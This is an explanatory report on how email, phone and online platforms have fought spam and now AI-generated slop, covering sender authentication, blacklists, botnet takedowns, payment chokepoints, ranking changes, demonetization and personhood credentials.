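The best-known figure for YouTube, 130,000 channels, comes from a version of the Google paper. Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) write in its abstract that the system terminated 50,000 groups of accounts, containing 130,000 channels, in six months at "a major Online Video Platform". The platform is most likely YouTube, which Google owns, but the abstract does not name it. The full paper by Mathur and colleagues gives test results but not this total. YouTube responded that the research did not reflect all the safeguards it uses to protect legitimate creators.

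Mathur and colleagues report that the platform reversed less than 1 percent of the decisions. Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* notes that 1 percent of 50,000 is still 500 groups, and that the figure leaves out anyone who never appealed or appealed and lost. In another version of the abstract, Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) put the false-positive rate below 0.05 percent in an evaluation of 16,250 candidate channels a week. At most eight channels a week would then be wrongly flagged, which is impressive if reviewers could reliably tell which channels were innocent.

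The totals also imply that the average group had only 2.6 channels, so many of these "networks" must have been two or three channels with the same apparent operator. A small media company that runs a few channels with a shared template and a fixed schedule could look much the same from the outside. Telling them apart then depends mostly on judging their content.

At the end of July 2026, LinkedIn added a "seems like AI slop" button to the menu on each post. Srinivasan said the company would use the reports to tune its models. More than a million people clicked the button in the first two weeks, according to Rogelberg. That is less than 0.1 percent of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion registered users, but spam filters have also learned from reports by a small minority of users.

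The new button is harder to use accurately than the old one, because people know whether they want an email but are bad at recognising AI writing. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found in 2023 that participants could tell AI-written personal profiles from human ones only 50 to 52 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing. People may therefore report posts for being dull, boastful or written in imperfect English. Those reports would still be useful if LinkedIn treated them as a measure of what people dislike and not as evidence of who wrote the post. Rivals could also use the button against one another, much as spammers abused the "not spam" button.

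Srinivasan said that views of posts LinkedIn classed as slop had fallen by 40 percent within a few weeks. The company decides which posts count as slop, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop reflects better feeds. LinkedIn has also disputed detection firms' estimates of how much of its content involves AI, according to *Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed?* (Shibu, 2026). Some of its other measures don't require a definition of slop. It blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comments a day, and it has replaced its "enhance your post" tool with one that only proofreads.

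European law requires platforms to file a statement of reasons when they restrict a post, which makes part of this activity visible. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) counted 153 million statements about synthetic media between September 2023 and April 2026, most of them from Facebook, Instagram, X and Threads. In about 98.9 percent of cases, the platform restricted only the content's visibility, mainly by removing it or ranking it lower, and took no action against the account or its income. Platforms attached a label in about 1.4 million cases, or less than 1 percent. They acted on their own initiative 98 percent of the time, rather than in response to complaints or legal orders.

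## Identifying senders and cutting off their income

A spammer can reword a message for almost nothing, but replacing a mail server, domain name or bank account takes time and money. Email providers therefore learned to judge messages by their sender as well as their content. Researchers and companies also tried to stop spammers from getting paid, because most would then have no reason to send spam.

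### Blacklists of mail servers

A computer that delivers email connects from a numbered internet address. It can't easily fake the address, because it needs the receiving server's replies to complete the delivery. In 1997 the engineer Paul Vixie began publishing a list of addresses that sent spam, and other blacklists followed. A mail server that uses a blacklist checks the address of each computer that connects and refuses mail from listed addresses before receiving any text. Rao and Reiley report that blacklists rejected 80 percent of the mail arriving at Yahoo in 2011, leaving the rest for the slower content filters.

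Botnets weakened blacklists by sending spam from huge numbers of home computers. Blacklist operators responded by adding whole ranges of home connections, since households normally send mail through a provider's server. Spammers then turned to hijacked webmail accounts. According to the MIT lecture notes on spam, nobody can blacklist Gmail or Yahoo without losing mail from millions of ordinary people. The notes put the price of a hijacked account at 1 to 5 cents. If a 5-cent account sends Gmail's limit of 500 messages before Google closes it, the account adds 10 cents to the cost of a thousand messages, which doubles the retail price of spam.

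Blacklists also harm innocent users. A hosting company may send mail for 500 small firms from one address. If a criminal hijacks one firm's account and the address ends up on a blacklist, the other 499 firms can't reach their customers either. Some blacklists deliberately list neighbouring addresses too, because a host that ignores complaints from strangers may listen to its own customers. A firm that objects has little recourse. In 2006 an American court ordered the blacklist operator Spamhaus to pay an email marketing company $11.7 million, but years of appeals reduced the award to $3.

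Filtering mail by sender reputation hurts small providers most. Sender reputation is the record of past conduct that other providers use to decide whether to accept a server's messages. A new server has no such record, so mail from its first customers may land in recipients' junk folders. A large provider has an established reputation and handles enough mail to spot a new spam campaign quickly. Rao and Reiley report that the three largest webmail firms' share of the market rose from 55 percent in 2006 to nearly 85 percent in 2012. Spam explains only part of that growth, because free storage and good software also attracted customers.

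### Checking the name on a message

An email has two sender addresses. The "From" line is the one people see, while mail servers use a hidden one to return undeliverable messages. Email's designers included no check on either, so anyone could write a bank's address in the From line. Three systems now work together to prevent this:

- *Sender Policy Framework (SPF).* The owner of a domain, such as a bank, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks the hidden address against that list.
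- *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM).* The sending server adds a digital signature, which the receiver checks with a key that the domain's owner has published. Changing the signed text breaks the signature.
- *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC).* The receiver checks that at least one of those tests succeeded for the domain in the From line. The domain's owner also publishes a request to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

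The third system is necessary because, as the table shows, a forger can pass the first two tests with his own domain while showing the reader the bank's address.

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own email | Passes for the bank | Passes for the bank | Pass |
| A forger's email with the bank's address in the From line | Passes for the forger's domain | Passes for the forger's domain | Fail |
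| A forger's email from a domain spelled almost like the bank's | Passes for that domain | Passes for that domain | Pass |
| The bank's email, forwarded unchanged by a university to a former student | Fails for the bank | Passes for the bank | Pass |
| A bank employee's message to a discussion list that adds a footer | Passes for the list's domain | Fails for the bank | Fail |

The last row is a false positive. When Yahoo asked other providers in April 2014 to reject mail that failed the test, discussion lists across the internet stopped working properly for Yahoo's users. The third row is more serious, because a fraudster can register a similar name and pass every test. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current technical standard, states that a pass doesn't make a message safe or desirable. A pass does let a provider build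 a reputation for each domain, which forgers can't damage and the owner can't shed by changing servers. According to *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026), the new version also lets owners set a policy for subdomains that don't exist, such as one for an invented "refunds" department.

Organisations were slow to adopt these systems voluntarily. Surveys collected in *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF on between 37 and 54 percent of the most popular websites' domains. The domain owner has to set it up, but much of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have received forged mail. Adoption was much faster when it was mandatory. After the US government ordered its civilian agencies in 2017 to adopt DMARC, the share that had done so rose from about 14 percent to over 91 percent in 18 months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026).

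### Rules for bulk senders

Google and Yahoo had similar power over companies, since few can do without access to Gmail users. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced rules for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. From February 2024 these senders had to authenticate their mail, offer one-click unsubscribing, act on unsubscribe requests within two days and keep spam complaints low. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* sets the limit at 0.3 percent, so 15 complaints about 5,000 delivered messages are too many. The limit works a little like an attention bond, because annoyed recipients can penalize the sender, but it requires no payments.

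Google tightened enforcement in November 2025. Microsoft had introduced its own rules for Outlook.com that May, and said it would send mail that broke them to the junk folder at first and reject it later. Microsoft requires large senders to pass both SPF and DKIM (*Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*), whereas DMARC requires only one.

Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65 percent, according to Google figures reported by the email security company Valimail in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. The drop doesn't show whether spam fell, because a shop that starts authenticating its newsletter lowers the count without sending any less, and spammers can authenticate their mail too. Spam's share of email traffic hardly changed between 2022 and 2025, by Kaspersky's measure. The rules made senders easier to identify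 and law-abiding ones easier to unsubscribe from, but there is little evidence that they reduced the amount of spam sent.

### Signing telephone calls

American phone companies use a comparable system called STIR/SHAKEN, which the largest had to adopt by the end of June 2021. The caller's phone company attaches a signed statement to each call, rating it A, B or C, and the recipient's company checks the signature. An "A" means that the signing company knows who the customer is and that the customer may use the number displayed. A "B" means that it knows only who the customer is, and a "C" means that it knows only where the call entered its network.

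Robocalls did not decline. The call-blocking company YouMail estimated that Americans received about 50 billion in 2021, 55 billion in 2023 and 53 billion in 2024. These totals include wanted calls such as pharmacy reminders, so fraudulent calls could have fallen somewhat, but the totals show no large effect.

Older telephone equipment can't carry the signatures, and measurements by the software company TransNexus suggest that only about four calls in ten arrive with one. A signature is also only as reliable as the company that signs. Lingo Telecom gave its top rating to the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, although they displayed someone else's number, and paid $1 million to settle the case. Phone companies earn money from the calls they carry, so a careless company profits from the unwanted calls it lets through. The MIT notes describe the same problem in China, where phone companies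 earned money from each spam text. Some Chinese spammers bypassed the companies by driving around with $1,600 devices that intercepted the connection between phones and masts and could send 200,000 texts a day.

Punishing the companies that carry illegal calls seems to have worked better than signatures alone. The Federal Trade Commission partly credits cases against these companies for the fall in robocall complaints after 2017. In August 2025 the Federal Communications Commission removed more than 1,200 phone companies from its register, which obliged other companies to refuse their calls. This is a blacklist with legal force, and like other blacklists it also harms innocent people, because a small phone company's honest customers lose their service.

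### Shutting down a botnet

In November 2008 internet carriers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose servers controlled several large botnets. Spam worldwide fell by half or more but recovered within months. McColo briefly got back online through another carrier, and the owners of the Rustock botnet used those hours to move their control servers to Russia.

Microsoft planned its attack on Rustock more thoroughly. It sued the unknown owners, partly for misusing its trademarks, and got a court order to seize their servers. On 16 March 2011 US marshals and Microsoft's investigators took them from hosting companies in seven American cities, while other companies blocked the domains that Rustock could have used as a backup. Roughly a million infected computers stopped receiving instructions, and spam fell by about a third.

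The computers were still infected, and other botnets kept sending spam. A takedown also requires months of investigation, while a criminal can buy access to new machines within days. Takedowns work best when a few botnets send most of the spam, as they did then.

### The banks behind the pills

Selling pills by spam requires a botnet, a registered domain, a website, a way to accept card payments and someone to post the goods. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for the part that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010, traced the shops behind them and placed more than 100 orders for remedies, replica goods and software, but not prescription drugs. They used a different prepaid Visa card for each order, so they could tell from the card records which bank had received the money.

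The records covered 76 purchases and named only 13 banks. Just three banks handled payments for over 95 percent of the goods that the spam advertised. The study also shows how much harder a bank is to replace than anything else a spammer uses:

| What the spammer loses | What a replacement takes |
|---|---|
| Infected computers | $5 to $200 per thousand |
| A domain name | Under $1 if bought in bulk |
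| A web server whose owner ignores complaints | From about $30 a month |
| An account for card payments | At least five days, often weeks, and a bank willing to take the risk |

Losing a bank is also expensive. Banks that accept risky customers commonly hold back 10 percent of each customer's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds. For a pharmacy with sales of $10 million a year, the bank would be holding up to $490,000, and the pharmacy could lose all of it if the bank closed the account.

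Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks refuse card payments to a short list of banks. Visa instead classed online pharmacies as high-risk in June 2011 and raised its fines. Drug and software makers began placing test orders on suspicious sites and reporting them to the card networks, which identified the seller's bank and threatened to fine it.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 sales programmes for two years. These businesses run the shops and pay spammers a commission. Whenever a programme stopped using one of its payment accounts, the researchers looked at the next order they placed with that programme. The table compares accounts that brand owners had complained about with other accounts.

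| Next test order | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Paid through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further successful order | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

When complaints forced them to look for a new bank, pharmacies nearly always found one, but software sellers often failed to. The software finding is based on only 16 accounts, but other evidence supports it. One programme told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. A forum user wrote that "the sun is setting" on the trade. McCoy and colleagues attribute the software sellers' difficulty to the persistence of one software company. It went after every programme selling its products, and then after each new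 account they opened, so even banks that specialised in risky customers had no reason to accept them.

Pharmacies had more money and faced less consistent pressure, so they adapted:

- They demanded photo identification or telephoned new customers to weed out investigators. One spammer complained that only about a tenth of his orders now went through.
- They disguised their sales. In 2010 nearly 90 percent of their card payments carried the correct code for medicines. By mid-2012 about 70 percent carried a false one, such as the code for groceries or cosmetics.
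- They sold generic versions of drugs instead of Viagra and Cialis, because only the owner of a brand could complain.

Some sellers tried bank transfers, cash on delivery or Bitcoin, but had little success because their customers wanted to pay by card. That may be less true today, since far more people own cryptocurrency and fraudsters routinely ask for it.

Payment companies can use the same power to stop lawful activity. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal cut off donations to WikiLeaks in December 2010, although no court had convicted it of a crime. In July 2025 the game shops Steam and itch.io removed or hid adult games under pressure from payment companies. Unlike a seller of counterfeit software, an unpopular publisher may have a good claim to a card account, but neither can easily appeal when a payment company cuts them off.

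### Content farms and Google's ranking

Few makers of slop take card payments. The content farms of the late 2000s are a closer precedent, because Google was their main source of readers and sold many of the advertisements on their pages. Demand Media, one of these farms, got more than a quarter of its 2010 revenue from Google.

On 24 February 2011 Google changed its ranking system, in an update later known as Panda. Its engineers had asked people to rate websites with questions such as whether they would trust the site with their credit card number, then built software to find sites resembling the badly rated ones. The update affected about 12 percent of American searches. It demoted 84 percent of the sites that users of Google's browser had blocked most often, although Google had not used the data on blocked sites to design it.

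The German firm Sistrix tracks how prominently sites appear in a large sample of searches. It estimated that Suite101 lost 94 percent of its visibility in the first round, EzineArticles 90 percent and HubPages 87 percent. Demand Media's main site, eHow, was unaffected until April, when it lost about two-thirds. Demand Media had gone public in January at $17 a share, and its shares ended the year below $7. Yahoo closed its own content farm in 2014.

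The farms declined slowly, however. Demand Media's total revenue kept growing until 2013, helped by its domain name business, and it had time to delete its worst articles. Panda also left the basic incentive in place. Publishers whose pages ranked well under the new system still received free readers and advertising income, and later publishers studied which pages ranked well.

Panda also hurt people who ran honest sites. It judged whole sites, so a good article could rank lower because of poor ones on the same site, and Google didn't tell owners what they had done wrong. The problem returned with later updates. HouseFresh, a small site whose staff test air purifiers, said in 2024 that it had lost more than 90 percent of its visitors from Google, while large publishers with less thorough reviews ranked above it. In March 2024, Google banned pages produced in bulk to manipulate its rankings,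 whether people or AI wrote them. It later said that its results contained 45 percent less low-quality, unoriginal content. That figure is Google's own, but Graphite found that people wrote most of the articles that rank well, which suggests that the ranking still limits the reach of AI text.

### Who pays for AI content

Makers of AI content earn money from advertising networks, platforms that share income with creators, and services that pay royalties on books or music. These companies need a name and a bank account before they can send money, so they can identify makers of AI content more easily than mail providers could identify spammers.

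Advertisers often don't know which sites they are paying to appear on. In 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found advertisements from 141 well-known brands on AI-written news sites. Google had placed more than 90 percent of them. The same year the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, found that about 15 percent of the online spending it examined went to sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. The share fell to about 6 percent a year later, after the publicity led advertisers to exclude such sites. The drop shows that advertisers can act quickly once they check where their money goes, though those who take part in these studies are probably more attentive than most.

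YouTube pays creators of ordinary videos 55 percent of the advertising income. The video software company Kapwing examined 15,000 of the most popular channels and found 278 that showed only AI-generated videos, according to Dömös (2026), in *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat*. These channels had 63 billion views, and Kapwing estimated that they earned about $117 million a year, an average of $421,000 each. Kapwing has no access to YouTube's accounts, so the true figure could be much lower, especially if some of the channels weren't receiving payments.

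YouTube has since tightened its policy several times. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports that YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and began testing viewer surveys to identify slop. People who make videos without appearing on camera complained that the crackdown hurt them too. Southern (2026), in *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid*, reports that in July 2026 YouTube named three kinds of content that can stop a channel from being paid, and said it was clarifying existing rules. YouTube still welcomed AI videos that followed the rules, according to McClure (2026) in *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*.

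Music services went further. Tidal banned AI music in November 2026. On 4 December YouTube announced that it would stop paying for fully AI-generated tracks, to "reduce the spread of low quality tracks", according to Stereogum's *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music* (2026). Hutchinson's *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (2026) reports that YouTube also said it wanted to connect fans with music made by humans. Kotzer's *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music* (2026) contrasts the decision with Google's large investments in AI. The word "fully" will be hard to apply, because YouTube would have to decide whether a generated track is still fully AI-generated if a producer sings one line over it.

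One Spotify rule needs no such judgement. Since 2024 a track has earned nothing until it reaches 1,000 plays in a year. At about 0.3 cents a play, someone with 10,000 tracks that each get 900 plays loses about $27,000, while a musician with one such track loses $2.70. The rule doesn't stop people who fake the plays. American prosecutors charged Michael Smith in 2024 with using automated accounts to play AI-generated songs. They said he had once estimated 661,440 plays a day at half a cent each, or $1.2 million a year. He spread the plays over thousands of songs so that no single song would look suspicious.

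Books have seen the least change. Since September 2023, Amazon has asked authors to tell it when they publish AI-generated text, but books disclosed this way could still earn royalties.

How well any of this works depends on what the content costs to make. A web page with five standard display advertisements earns at most half a cent per visitor. A content farm that paid $20 for an article needed 4,000 visitors to break even, and would have needed 40,000 if the advertising network had refused to pay for nine pages in ten. A page from GPT-6 Luna costs about 0.03 cents. Withholding payment page by page does little against text this cheap, because the publisher would break even at about seven visitors per page even if the network refused to pay for 99 AI pages in 100.

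Closing the publisher's account is more effective, because a new one takes time to earn anything. A YouTube channel generally needs 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in a year before it can share in the advertising income. The owner of a closed channel has to build an audience again, much as a pharmacy had to find a new bank. But a wrong decision does the same harm to an honest creator, so the operator needs stronger evidence and a proper appeals process.

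Much AI content earns no direct income. A consultant who posts AI-written advice on LinkedIn wants clients or a better job, so cutting off payments for posts would hardly affect him.

### Signed files and proof of personhood

Provenance records do for pictures and video roughly what DKIM does for email. The main system, Content Credentials, comes from a group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program computes a fingerprint of the file, adds details such as the date and the tools used, and signs the result. Later programs can add their own signed entries. Anyone can then check who signed the file and whether it has changed since.

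The records disappear when someone takes a screenshot or a platform strips them out. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a valid record to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it was artificial. The signature can also be wrong. Also in 2025, a photographer used the multiple-exposure mode on a Nikon camera to make it sign an image it hadn't taken, and Nikon cancelled the certificates it had issued. As with DMARC, a correct signature doesn't show whether the content is worth anyone's time. Signatures are most useful to a news agency that wants to prove a photograph is its own.

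Proof of personhood is meant to stop one person from getting around an upload limit by opening a hundred accounts. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues described "personhood credentials" for this purpose. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who has no credential yet. The person can then prove to a website that they have one without revealing their name. Each website receives a different code, so companies can't combine their records. A second account on the same site would produce the same code as the first.

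World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, issues a similar credential after scanning a person's iris. Regulators in several places, including Spain and Hong Kong, ordered it to stop collecting scans because of privacy concerns. Any such scheme would also exclude people who can't or won't register, and whoever issues the credentials could decide who gets to speak.

People might also rent out their credentials. Websites once tried to keep out automated accounts with CAPTCHAs, puzzles that only people could solve. Spammers hired people to solve them for about a tenth of a cent each, according to the MIT notes. A rented credential would cost more, because each person has only one. At $10 a month and 500 emails a day, it would add about 67 cents per thousand messages. That would ruin an ordinary spammer, who pays 10 cents per thousand, but not a fraudster who earns an average of $50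 per thousand. The credential also can't show who wrote the text, so a verified person could still publish whatever a chatbot produced.

### Persuaders who need no sales

Political persuaders pay to send their messages and expect votes or influence in return, so there may be no income to cut off. Staff at Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as American activists on social media before the 2016 US election. According to the US indictment, the agency was part of an operation with a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million by September 2016, so losing advertising revenue would have made little difference to it.

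During the same election, young people in the Macedonian town of Veles ran more than 100 websites with stories supporting Donald Trump, many of them false. They did it for the advertising money, and Google and Facebook responded by barring such sites from their advertising networks. Readers might not have noticed any difference between a Veles story and one from a Russian agency, but only the Veles publishers depended on those networks.

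AI makes it cheaper to publish without earning any income. The American Sunlight Project estimated that the pro-Russian Pravda network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year by early 2025, although its sites had few human readers. Researchers suspect the articles are meant for the software that collects text for chatbots. Generating 3.6 million 500-word pages with GPT-6 Luna would cost about $1,200, which almost any government, political party or wealthy individual could pay.

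Identification still works against persuaders who operate openly. American phone companies require organisations that send bulk texts from ordinary numbers to register, and they block those that don't. If a registered campaign uses AI to hold text conversations, people can therefore complain about it by name, and it can lose its number. A foreign agency can avoid this by hiring a local firm or hijacking accounts, but it then has to keep replacing them as platforms find them. Unlike a spammer, it can carry on at a loss for as long as its sponsor will pay.
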